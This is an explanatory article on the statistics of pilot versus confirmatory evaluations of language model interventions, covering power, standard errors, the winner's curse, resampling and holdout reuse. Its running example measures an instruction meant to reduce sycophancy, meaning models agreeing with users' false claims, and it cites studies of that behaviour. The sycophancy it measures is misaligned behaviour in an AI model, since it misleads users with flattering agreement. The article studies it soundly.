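# Combining Pilot and Confirmatory Evaluations of Language Model Interventions

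## What are pilot and confirmatory evaluations, and why does the difference matter?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. An evaluation is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure how a model behaves. Researchers run many evaluations to find out whether an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the model or its setting, changes that behaviour. The intervention may be a sentence added to the prompt, further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning), different software around the model (a scaffold), or a direct adjustment of the model's internal activity while it runs (activation steering).

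Researchers usually try an intervention on a small scale first. This pilot run lets them check the procedure, choose among options or decide whether to continue. They then base their claim on a confirmatory run, for which they fix the hypothesis, outcome measure, data and analysis before anyone can see the results.

The difference matters because a statistical error rate describes a whole procedure. A false positive rate of 2.5% means that a researcher who follows the stated procedure with a useless intervention will report an effect one time in forty. If she tested four interventions and reported the best result as though she had tested only one, she followed a different procedure, with a higher error rate than the one she reports.

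### How researchers measure an intervention

In our invented example, a researcher tries to make a model less sycophantic by adding an instruction to the prompt. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) calls models sycophantic when they tailor their responses to a user's opinion even when that opinion is not objectively correct. In its experiments, sycophantic models agreed with plainly wrong addition statements because the user did. Our example concerns this factual kind of sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) includes a real instruction of the same type, placed before every prompt: "Do not be sycophantic. Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer."

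Each item in her evaluation is a short message in which a user asserts something false and asks whether the model agrees. The model answers every item once without the instruction and once with it, and she keeps everything else the same. The model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may agree with the user on one attempt and disagree on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* points out that evaluation software often treats models as deterministic.

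Each response then needs a score. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) ran an experiment close to the invented one on nine models with downloadable weights. For statements built on unsupported assumptions, the models answered AGREE or DISAGREE, and a fixed rule counted AGREE as sycophantic. Open-ended advice has no such word to count, so they used GPT-4 as a judge to label each response according to a written rubric. On a sample of 500 responses, the judge's labels matched human labels in 86.4% of the cases that the annotators could decide. Many of the mismatches involved responses that expressed empathy without clearly endorsing the user's view.

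The effect is the difference between the two rates of sycophantic responses, in percentage points (pp), with a reduction counted as positive. If the rate falls from 30% to 25%, the effect is 5 pp, although the relative reduction is one sixth.

The size of the measured effect depends a good deal on the test items. In a check on part of their data, Huang and colleagues found that an instruction to judge independently reduced agreement with unsupported statements by 19.6 percentage points. The reduction was 4.2 points on moral disputes, where the sycophantic answer was to side with a poster whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

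The same instruction can even reverse a bias in one model but not in another. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared models' responses to two versions of 60 disputes, with the user as one party in the first version and as the other party in the second. When told not to be sycophantic, Qwen2.5-7B still overwhelmingly sided with the user, while GPT-4.1 switched from favouring the user to favouring the opponent.

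So a measured effect depends on the protocol as well as the instruction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the protocol as the full set of operational procedures, including how items are chosen, prompts are formatted, the model is queried and outputs are scored. The guidance covers tests of capability and excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, but the same definition works for evaluations of sycophancy.

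### What the statistics mean

Suppose the researcher's confirmatory run has 800 items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items of an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible items, and the quantity of interest is the average over that population. In the example, the instruction's true effect is to lower the rate of sycophancy by 5 pp across all the items she might have drawn. Her measured effect will differ somewhat from the true effect because the items are sampled at random and the model's responses vary randomly. The standard error is the typical size of this difference.

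She has two scores for each item, 1 for a sycophantic response and 0 for any other. The paired difference is the first score minus the second. It is 1 where the instruction removed the sycophancy, −1 where sycophancy appeared only with the instruction, and 0 where nothing changed. If the run happened to land exactly on the true effect, and the rate without the instruction were 30%, the counts could look like this:

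| | Sycophantic with instruction | Not sycophantic with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic without instruction | 119 | 121 |
| Not sycophantic without instruction | 81 | 479 |

The model improved on 121 items and got worse on 81, a net gain of 40 items out of 800, or 5 pp. The standard deviation of the paired differences, a measure of how widely they scatter, is 0.5. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, which is $0.5/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.018$, or 1.8 pp.

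Now suppose that she had used one set of 800 items without the instruction and a different set of 800 with it, and then subtracted the two averages. The standard error would have been 2.2 pp, and she would have needed about 1,270 items in each set to get back to 1.8. The reason is that some items tempt the model under both conditions and many tempt it under neither. With separate sets, one set may contain more tempting items than the other, and this shows up as a spurious difference. When the same item appears in both conditions, its difficulty largely cancels. In symbols,

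$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

where A and B are the two scores on an item. The covariance, which measures how far the scores rise and fall together, is zero for separate sets and usually positive for shared items. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of different frontier models on popular evaluations. The counts in the table imply 0.37, so the example is not a generous one.

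A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured effect. For a measured effect of 5 pp on 800 items, it runs from 1.5 to 8.5 pp. The 95% means that if the researcher repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

The p-value, here about 0.002, is the probability of getting a reduction at least as large as the measured one if the instruction did nothing. People often misread it as the probability that the instruction does nothing, but calculating that would require some prior view of how often such instructions work.

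Before the run, the researcher sets a significance level, the p-value below which she will declare an effect. She chooses a one-sided level of 2.5%, so only a reduction in sycophancy can count as success. If the instruction has no effect, she will still declare success 2.5% of the time, which is the false positive rate (or type I error rate). She should still report a result in the wrong direction, and GPT-4.1's swing against the user shows that such results occur.

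Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size when it exists. Miller gives a formula for the number of items, which for this example comes to

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.5^2}{0.05^2}\approx 785.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from a wish for 80% power, the 0.5 from the scatter of the paired differences and the 0.05 from the effect to be detected. Hence the 800 items. The pilot in the example has 50, and the same arithmetic gives a very different picture for it:

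| | Pilot run | Confirmatory run |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 50 | 800 |
| Standard error | 7.1 pp | 1.8 pp |
| Smallest reduction that counts as significant | 13.9 pp | 3.5 pp |
| Power for a true effect of 5 pp | 11% | 81% |

The pilot column probably understates the uncertainty. All these formulas rest on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that error bars based on this theorem don't adequately estimate uncertainty in small evaluations. The formulas also assume that the items are independent. If the researcher wrote ten items around each false claim, the ten would tend to succeed or fail together, and she would have less information than the item count suggests. Anthropic found that on popular evaluations with grouped questions, the correct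 standard error can be more than three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Confidence intervals have a further limit that is harder to fix with formulas. They account for which items happened to be sampled, but not for other choices the researcher could have made. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports that rephrasing the prompt or switching the judge can change results enough to reverse a conclusion, and that ordinary intervals leave this variation out. More data makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around an estimate that might have been different with another judge.

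### What an early run is for

With 11% power, the pilot is a poor test of whether the instruction works, but it may still be a good pilot because pilots are seldom meant to test the hypothesis.

The most basic use of a pilot is to check the procedure: whether the model answers in a form that the scoring rule can parse, whether the judge agrees with a person who reads the same responses, and whether any of the "false" claims are actually true. Fifty items are often enough. Under two conditions they yield 100 responses, so a fault that spoils a fifth of them will appear about twenty times, and anyone who reads the output will notice it.

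A pilot can also help the researcher choose between options, such as four wordings of the instruction when she can test only one in the confirmatory evaluation. This use requires more care because she is now comparing results, and the best-scoring wording's lead is probably due in part to luck.

Estimating the effect requires the most data. With a standard error of 7 pp, the pilot cannot distinguish a 5 pp effect from no effect. Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues describe one exception in *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*. If a manipulation is worth using only when it produces a clearly noticeable change, a fairly small pilot may be enough to judge whether it can produce one. They also recommend using pilot data to estimate the variability of the outcome, which is the 0.5 in the example's sample-size formula.

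Seetahul and colleagues define a pilot by its function, which is to inform later decisions, whereas a main study is used to judge the claim. Sample size doesn't affect this distinction, so a run of 5,000 items whose purpose is to choose a wording is still a pilot.

An analysis is exploratory if the researcher chose it, or was free to change it, after seeing some of the relevant results. Pilots lend themselves to exploratory analysis but need not contain any. For example, her pilot has a fixed analysis if she writes down in advance that she will abandon the judge when it disagrees with her own reading on more than ten of the 100 responses, and then counts the disagreements.

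A confirmatory run can also include exploratory work. Suppose that after running the 800 items, she notices that the instruction seems to help most with medical claims. Her main result keeps its 2.5% error rate, but the medical finding has no known error rate because nobody can say how many other patterns she would have noticed. If she chooses the main outcome itself only after seeing the results, the run isn't confirmatory, however many items it had. A time-stamped plan (a preregistration) lets outsiders check which analyses she planned before seeing the results.

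### Decisions between the two runs

Suppose the pilot shows that, with the instruction, the model improved on eight items and got worse on five, a net reduction of 6 pp (p-value about 0.20). This result is mildly encouraging but could easily be due to chance. The researcher can now continue as planned, reword the instruction, switch to another judge or drop some items. Any of these choices can be reasonable, but each can make the later result look stronger than it is.

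Problems arise mostly when readers cannot see the search that led to a study's design. Seetahul and colleagues point out that when this search goes unreported, the main study's p-value may be valid for the stated design while the evidence as a whole is weaker than it appears. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a protocol in rounds to record what they changed in each round, why, and how the results shifted.

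Continuing can bias the final count, even though it looks like the most innocent of the four. If she continues only when a pilot leans the right way, chance will on average have inflated the results of the pilots she keeps, and adding their items to the final count will inflate it too.

Rewording has a similar effect when she tries several versions and keeps the best-scoring one. Fresh items will give an unbiased estimate for that wording, but they will not support the broader claim that telling a model to avoid sycophancy works, because the wordings that failed are also evidence about that claim.

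Switching the judge can introduce a bias that testing on new items does not remove. Suppose the instruction makes the model open with a polite reservation before agreeing with the user anyway, and the new judge scores the reservation as disagreement. This systematic error inflates the measured effect, and it will recur in the confirmatory run and in any replication that uses the same judge.

Dropping items is the quickest way to improve a pilot result. The five items on which the model got worse may well look ambiguous on a second reading, as most items do when the reader hopes to find a flaw. Without them, the pilot shows eight improvements in 45 items, a reduction of almost 18 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01. If she includes those 45 items and their responses in the final sample, part of that gain will carry over into the final result. If she models 800 new items on them, the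 confirmatory run will measure the instruction's effect on the kind of item that happens to suit it.

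## What can a small pilot run tell you?

A 50-item pilot is good for finding faults in an evaluation but bad for measuring effects. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies*, a guide for social scientists who run experiments, notes that researchers typically run pilots while they can still improve the design.

### Faults in the procedure

The pilot should include both conditions, even though one would be enough to test most of the software. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, guidance from a US government health research centre, similarly recommends a comparison group in clinical pilots because it gives a more realistic picture of how the procedure will run. The instruction also changes how the model writes, so a scoring rule that works without it may fail with it. A fault that affects one condition more than the other looks like an effect of the instruction.

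The researcher first checks the exact text that reached the model. A scaffold can drop or overwrite an instruction without an error message. The failure may not be visible in the scores, because some answers will change between the two conditions anyway.

Next, she checks the parsing. If the software counts a response as sycophantic whenever it contains the letters "agree", it will also count "I disagree". A dozen handwritten responses with known answers would expose this mistake. She also counts the real responses that the software cannot classify, separately for each condition, and gives them their own label. If the software scores them as 0 without flagging them, they are counted as non-sycophantic. Suppose the instruction makes 5% of the responses unreadable to the software, and all of them are agreements in unusual wording. She would then measure a 5 pp reduction that never happened.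 A parsing error in a study by Gringras, which a later section describes, was much larger, at 48 pp.

The researcher also counts refusals, empty responses and responses that hit the length limit in each condition, and decides how the confirmatory run will score them. A model that refuses to discuss a medical claim neither agrees with the user nor corrects them. An instruction that makes the model write more will cause more responses to hit the limit before they reach a verdict.

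She should also read the responses, since none of these counts can replace that. She can put each user message in a spreadsheet row beside both responses, the answer that the software extracted and the judge's label. She then hides the labels and the condition, decides which responses are sycophantic, and compares her decisions with the judge's labels. Hiding the labels matters because a borderline response looks more sycophantic to someone who knows that the judge labelled it so. If she can't read all 100 responses, she should start with the items whose scores changed, since they alone determine the measured effect. She should also read a random sample of the others, where a scoring error may have hidden a change.

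The pilot also shows whether the items leave room for an effect. If the model agrees with the user on only one item in 50 without the instruction, there is little sycophancy to reduce (a floor effect), and adding similar items will not reveal a 5 pp reduction. If it agrees on nearly every item with or without the instruction (a ceiling effect), the items may elicit agreement too strongly for any instruction to help. In either case, she needs different kinds of false claim.

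She should not simply keep the items on which the model agreed in the pilot. Suppose the model agrees half the time on every item. When she runs the kept items again, it will agree on only about half of them. If she reuses the pilot responses as her baseline, an instruction with no effect will seem to halve the rate of sycophancy.

Cost is the easiest thing to estimate from a pilot. The confirmatory run has 16 times as many items, so its estimated cost is 16 times the pilot's bill, including charges for the judge and any retries after errors.

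### What a clean pilot rules out

Suppose she finds no refusals among the 50 responses with the instruction. The standard error is then also zero, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 responses can't prove that the model never refuses.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same failure in real results from a 20-question test of tool use, where some intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range. They then drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%.

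For a single rate, they recommend either of two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which keeps every candidate rate that the data do not contradict, using the standard error that each candidate would imply:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, N is the number of responses and z is 1.96. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates on the data. After k refusals in N responses, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k) distribution. With no refusals in 50 responses, both intervals have an upper limit of about 7%. In a run of 800 items, 7% would be 56 refusals, which is more than the 40 items behind the 5 pp effect. So finding no refusals in the pilot is not a good reason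 to stop counting them in the confirmatory run.

The 92.5% is an average over rates from 0 to 1, and the standard interval performs worst near 0 and 1. It would therefore be less reliable for a refusal rate near 1% than for a sycophancy rate near 30%, and low rates like that 1% matter most when she is looking for faults.

A pilot estimates the intervention's effect by comparing two scores on each item, one with the intervention and one without. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such paired comparisons with few items and found that the intervals from every non-Bayesian method they tried contained the true value much less often than their stated confidence level. They recommend a Bayesian model that allows for the correlation between the two scores on an item, and they consider a simpler version that ignores the pairing to be a reasonable substitute.

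### Why a promising pilot exaggerates the effect

If the intervention truly reduces sycophancy by 5 pp, the pilot's standard error of 7.1 pp means that 95% of pilot estimates will fall between a 19 pp reduction and a 9 pp increase. Nearly a quarter will wrongly show an increase.

About one pilot in ten will be statistically significant. To be significant, a pilot must show a reduction of at least 13.9 pp, nearly three times the true effect, so every significant pilot greatly overestimates the effect. On average, these pilots show a reduction of about 17 pp. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It is much smaller in the confirmatory run, where the threshold is 3.5 pp, below the true effect, and significant results average about 5.6 pp.

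The average reduction over all pilots is still 5 pp. The bias appears when the researcher pursues only the encouraging ones, even if she doesn't use a significance test to choose them. If she pursues every pilot that shows a reduction of at least 5 pp, those pilots will show an average reduction of about 11 pp, roughly twice the true effect.

*The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (Simonsohn, 2013) describes the same mistake among researchers who repeat published experiments. They choose their sample size by assuming the published effect is correct, but journals have mostly published significant results, which tend to overestimate the effect.

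### Studies planned from a pilot's effect

The number of items a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so planning for even a moderately exaggerated effect makes the study much too small. In an example from *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026), a team plans for its pilot estimate of 0.04 when the true effect is 0.01, and would need 16 times the sample it calculated. If the sycophancy pilot showed 14 pp, a researcher who planned for that estimate would choose a confirmatory run of 100 items, which would have 17% power to detect the true effect of 5 pp.

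*Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) lists warnings against this practice from as early as 1978. Two sets of simulations show how it does damage.

Westlund and Stuart (2016), in *The Nonuse, Misuse, and Proper Use of Pilot Studies in Experimental Evaluation Research*, looked at the decision to proceed. In their simulations, a pilot led to a full trial only if its estimate exceeded the smallest important effect, which they set at 0.25 standard deviations. They simulated 100,000 pilots for each of several true effects:

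| True effect (standard deviations) | Pilots that led to a full trial | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 19% | Stop |
| 0.20 | 43% | Stop |
| 0.50 | 81% | Proceed |
| 0.80 | 97% | Proceed |

These percentages apply to pilots with about 25 people per group. The sycophancy pilot would do slightly worse. With a threshold of 5 pp, a useless instruction would pass in 24% of pilots, and an instruction whose true effect was exactly 5 pp would be rejected in half of them. Westlund and Stuart also simulated the errors that result from using the effect measured in a pilot to set the size of the full trial.

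Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, focused on that second use in experiments that compare separate groups of people. They found two sources of bias. The first is the choice of effect measure, since some common measures overestimate the effect in small samples (a plain difference between two rates does not). The second is follow-up bias, which arises when researchers pursue only those pilots whose power calculation gives a feasible sample size for the main study. In their simulations, main studies planned from small pilots missed their intended power even without publication bias.

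*Sample Size Justification*, a textbook chapter, gives an example of how a pilot can end up without a follow-up study. The true effect explains 5.9% of the variation in the outcome, but a pilot with three groups of 25 people can easily produce an estimate of 1%. A power calculation based on that estimate gives a required sample of 957 observations. A team that cannot collect that many gives up, while a team whose pilot happened to give a larger estimate goes ahead.

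We can calculate the loss in the sycophancy example from the bell curve. Suppose the researcher follows up every pilot that showed a reduction and gives each confirmatory run as many items as it needs for 80% power at the reduction its pilot showed. The average power of those runs is about 56%. If she can use at most 800 items per run, she drops every pilot that showed a reduction of less than about 5 pp, which is half of them. Average power then falls to about 35%, and the typical run she carries out has about 200 items.

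Power falls short of 80% even without the budget limit because overestimates and underestimates of the effect do not cancel out. Ellenbach, Wilcke and colleagues (2026), in *Minimising sample size across analysis strategies in preclinical research*, attribute this to the non-linear relation between sample size and power. A pilot that underestimates the effect leads to an oversized run, which can add at most 20 points of power, while one that overestimates it can reduce power by far more.

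They focus on a further mistake, choosing the analysis that seems to need the fewest observations. In their invented example, an expert's guess about the outcome happens to favour a t-test, which appears to need 308 people per group, the fewest of three methods. Under the probabilities that they then assume to be true, the t-test needs 604, the most of the three. A researcher who compares several analyses on her pilot data and picks the one with the smallest estimated sample size runs the same risk.

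Corrections can do little for a pilot this small. The textbook chapter describes one, safeguard power, which chooses a sample size large enough to detect an effect at the lower end of a 60% confidence interval around the pilot's estimate. For a pilot that showed a reduction of 6 percentage points, that lower end is very close to zero, and no run of practical size could detect an effect so small.

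### Planning from the smallest effect worth detecting

Instead, the researcher can decide which effect would matter and plan for that. She might judge that an instruction that must be included in every prompt is worth having only if it prevents a sycophantic response to at least five messages in 100. She can defend this figure without any pilot data. It also makes the power calculation easy to interpret, because the run will detect a true effect of 5 pp or more at least 80% of the time. The run may well miss a smaller effect, but she has already decided that a smaller effect would not justify the instruction.

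She now needs only the variance of the paired differences, $s^2$, from the pilot. Each difference is 1, 0 or −1, so the variance is the share of items whose score changed, minus the square of the average difference. In the 800-item table of the previous section, 202 scores changed, which gives $0.2525-0.05^2=0.25$. With d for the smallest effect worth detecting, the sample-size formula of the previous section is

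$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2},$$

which gives 784 items here (785 with less rounded constants). With the same variance, she would need 196 items to detect 10 pp and 4,900 to detect 2 pp.

A pilot's variance estimate is also uncertain. If a quarter of all items change their score in the long run, about 95% of 50-item pilots will contain between 7 and 19 such items. The last column below shows the power each plan would actually have to detect a 5 pp effect.

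| Scores that changed in the pilot | Estimated $s^2$ | Items planned | Actual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 50 | 0.14 | 432 | 55% |
| 13 of 50 | 0.26 | 808 | 81% |
| 19 of 50 | 0.38 | 1,184 | 93% |

An unlucky pilot can therefore still underestimate the variance and make the confirmatory run too small. But the required number of items rises only in proportion to the variance, whereas overestimating the effect by a factor of three leaves the run with a ninth of the items it needs.

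In *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014) simulated how such estimates vary with the size of clinical pilots, and they note that some statisticians suggest inflating the estimates. The researcher could plan for a share of changed scores that the true share has only about a 20% chance of exceeding, given the usual sampling error. If 13 scores changed in her pilot, she would plan for a share of about 32% and need about 980 items.

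She could also choose a sample size without the pilot's estimate. If the model's scores under the two conditions were unrelated, with rates of 30% and 25%, then 40% of the items would change and she would need 1,247 items. Scores on shared items are usually positively related, so this is a safe upper figure as long as the rates are about right. She can often add the extra 460 items as a precaution, whereas a clinical trial could seldom recruit 60% more patients.

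If she writes several items about each false claim, she must multiply the total number of items by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per claim and $\rho$ is the correlation between paired differences on the same claim. With ten items per claim and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so she needs about 1,490 items instead of 784.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether pilot data can predict this penalty. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. The standard deviation of a model's score from one draw to the next was 2.7 pp when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 pp when they came from ten. Using pilot data on 15 other questions, Qiu predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. These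 are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and single predictions were off by between −13% and +16%. The prediction was this close only after Qiu allowed for the limited stock of templates, as the simple formula without that adjustment gave a factor of 2.77.

Qiu measured the scores of single systems, and paired differences may not behave the same way. Pairing removes much of the variation in how tempting the claims are, but an instruction that works for medical claims and fails for historical ones will still produce differences that cluster. The researcher can look for this only if her pilot has at least two items on each of many claims, say two on each of 25. Even then, the estimate of $\rho$ will be rough. Qiu cites simulations of clinical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate it well. Writing more claims with fewer items on each is safer.

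## What counts as new data when a model can be rerun at will?

The sycophancy researcher can get another 50 paired differences in a few minutes by running her script again on the same items, whereas a clinical trial that needs more data has to recruit more patients. Her new differences will not be quite the same as the first 50, because the model picks its words partly at random. For some claims they count as new data, but for most of the claims she is likely to make, new responses to old items add much less than they seem to.

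A second run can confirm different things depending on what the researcher changes. In the table, "source" means the process that produced the items, such as one person working through a list of common misconceptions or a program that fills in templates.

| Second run | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same items, new samples | The effect on these items was not a fluke of the model's random word choice | Whether the effect holds for other false claims |
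| New items, same source | The effect holds for the kind of item this source produces | Whether it depends on how this source writes items |
| New items, another source | The effect does not depend on one source's style or topics | Whether other models respond in the same way |
| New model | The effect is not peculiar to the first model | How large the effect is on the first model |

Running the same items again is enough when a researcher cares only about those items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are published in advance. A company might also keep a fixed list of 50 questions that its model must never get wrong. Our researcher wants to make a claim about false statements in general, so her 50 items are only a sample.

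### How far resampling can go

Suppose she puts each of n items to the model K times under each condition. The kth paired difference on item i is then

$$d_{ik}=\mu+b_i+e_{ik}.$$

Here μ is the average effect over all the items she might have drawn, $b_i$ is the amount by which this item's own effect differs from that average, and $e_{ik}$ is the random variation from one attempt to the next. Averaging K attempts divides the variance of $e$ by K but does nothing to $b_i$, which is the same every time. Averaging over n independent items then divides everything by n:

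$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/K}{n}.$$

The between-item variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the effect differs from item to item. The within-item variance $\sigma_w^2$ is the sum of the response variances under the two conditions. Miller derives a slightly more general version of the same result that allows a different number of samples in each condition.

Suppose the between-item variance is 0.10 and the within-item variance is 0.15. They add up to the 0.25 of the earlier calculations.

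| Design | Paired differences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items, sampled once | 50 | 7.1 pp |
| 50 items, sampled 16 times | 800 | 4.7 pp |
| 50 items, sampled endlessly | no limit | 4.5 pp |
| 125 fresh items, sampled once | 125 | 4.5 pp |
| 800 fresh items, sampled once | 800 | 1.8 pp |

The two designs with 800 paired differences need the same number of model calls, but one has a standard error more than two and a half times as large as the other. No amount of resampling the 50 items will give her a more precise estimate than 125 fresh items would.

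The formula also shows what happens if she treats all 800 differences from the 50 items as independent. She would calculate a standard error of 1.8 pp, when the correct figure is 4.7 pp. If the instruction had no average effect, she would then declare a reduction about 23% of the time instead of 2.5%. To avoid this, Miller recommends averaging the attempts on each item and calculating the standard error from those averages.

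Resampling is still worthwhile when items are expensive. If an item costs c times as much to write as a pair of responses costs to generate, then for a fixed budget the variance is smallest at

$$K=\sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}.$$

If a doctor writes the items and each one costs as much as 100 pairs of responses, this gives about 12 samples per item. If a program writes the items at almost no cost, one sample per item is enough, and the rest of the budget should go to more items.

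Wang measured the within-item and between-item parts of the variance for many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, and found that the within-item part was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error due to random responses. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, averaging over many responses reduced the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

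That large gain seems to favour resampling, but endlessly resampling 50 items could still leave a standard error of 3.2 pp. This could happen if the MATH500 ratio held for sycophancy, because the between-item variance would then be up to a fifth of the total, or 0.05. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, and an instruction whose effect depends on the topic could produce a larger between-item variance than a comparison of two similar models on mathematics problems.

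She can estimate the split from the pilot by running every item at least twice under each condition. The variance of the item averages includes $\sigma_w^2/K$, which she has to subtract to get the between-item variance. With two samples per item, she would expect to get 0.175 without the subtraction, when the between-item variance is 0.10. In one of Wang's checks, with five samples per question, omitting this correction caused a relative error of 70% even with 2,000 data points.

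### Reruns at temperature 0

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. If a researcher repeats the pilot at this setting, nearly every response will be the same as before, apart from small differences caused by how the provider's hardware does the arithmetic. The agreement between the two runs will show only that the researcher's software works.

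Such stability can be mistaken for precision. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance and shows why with a true-or-false test. Suppose the model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the average within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model gets every question above one half right and every other question wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Averaging repeated answers to each question could have reduced the original within-question variance, but it cannot reduce the added between-question variance.

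Wang found the same pattern in real data. On CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, most of the noise was within items at temperature 0.8 and between items at 0.2, but the total noise was similar at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change what she is measuring. If the probabilities in Miller's example run from one third to 1, the average score is 67% with ordinary sampling and 75% at temperature 0. She should therefore test the model at the temperature people will use. If that temperature is 0, she should collect more items instead of resampling.

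### New wording for old items

A researcher who needs 800 items and has 50 can ask a language model to reword each one 16 times. How much this adds depends on whether the instruction's effect varies with the false claim or with the wording. If the effect varied only with the claim, the rewordings would add no more information than 16 samples of each original item, and the standard error would again be 4.7 pp. If half of the between-item variance came from the claim and half from the wording, the standard error would be 3.5 pp, the same as for 200 unrelated items. That 200 is the effective sample size, which is the item count (800) divided by the design effect from the previous section (4).

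Group size matters a lot in real evaluations. The threefold gap between the correct and naive standard errors mentioned earlier comes from the reading test DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage. Miller found a ratio of only 1.10 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, and 1.88 on MGSM, where each mathematics problem appears in ten languages. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated groups of 8 to 24 questions and found average ratios between 1.4 and 2.1, depending on how strongly the scores within a group were related.

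Related items can also link the two runs. If the confirmatory set contains reworded pilot items, or reuses some of the pilot items, as the second phase of Gringras's study did, then some of the pilot's chance error carries over into the confirmatory result.

### Items that have shaped the instruction

Suppose the pilot shows a reduction of 14 pp when the true effect is 5 pp. The extra 9 pp is luck. According to the formula, an average of 40% of it (0.10 out of 0.25) comes from drawing items on which the instruction works unusually well, and 60% comes from responses that happened to make the effect look larger.

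If she reruns the same 50 items with new samples, she removes the luck in the responses but not in the items, so she should expect a reduction of about 8.6 pp. With many repetitions, her estimate will settle close to 8.6 pp and look increasingly certain, even though she should expect 5 pp on fresh items. A successful rerun of the pilot items is therefore weak evidence for the broad claim, especially if she reran them because the pilot result was good.

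Tuning the instruction makes this worse. Suppose she reads the responses, notices that the model gives in whenever the user claims to be a nurse, and adds a sentence about professional credentials. The new instruction will do better on the pilot items because she wrote it with them in mind. This is a good way to improve an instruction, but she can no longer use those items, even with newly sampled responses, to measure how well it works on messages she hasn't read.

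The simplest remedy is to seal some items before the work starts. She writes 850 items, randomly picks 50 for the pilot, and gives the other 800 to a colleague, who runs the final instruction on them once. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same source. She can tune the instruction on the 50 as much as she likes, and the sealed items will still give an unbiased estimate for the final version.

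A problem arises when the sealed items give a disappointing result and she wants to revise the instruction and try again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly reusing such a set, called a holdout, can make its results unreliable. They generated 10,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and labeled every record by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label, checked each correlation on a holdout of another 10,000 records, and kept those that passed. The analyst then combined the best 500 into one predictor and tested it on the same holdout, where it appeared to be right more than 63% of the time.

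Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst can learn from each look. In its main version, Thresholdout, she requests a quantity such as the rate of sycophancy under a new instruction, and the software calculates it on both her working data and the holdout. If the two figures are close, it returns only the one from her working data, so she learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results. In the coin-toss experiment this prevented the false 63%, and in a second experiment, where 20 attributes did carry information, the analyst still found a good predictor.

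An evaluation with a few hundred items is too small for the mathematical guarantee. The theorem requires about nine million items to answer 20 questions about a rate to within 5 pp with 95% confidence and with one case of overfitting allowed. Dwork and colleagues don't mean these constants for direct use, and their own experiment used looser settings than the proof needs. The method is also limited because the number of wrong hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points this out and proposes a holdout that returns only yes or no.

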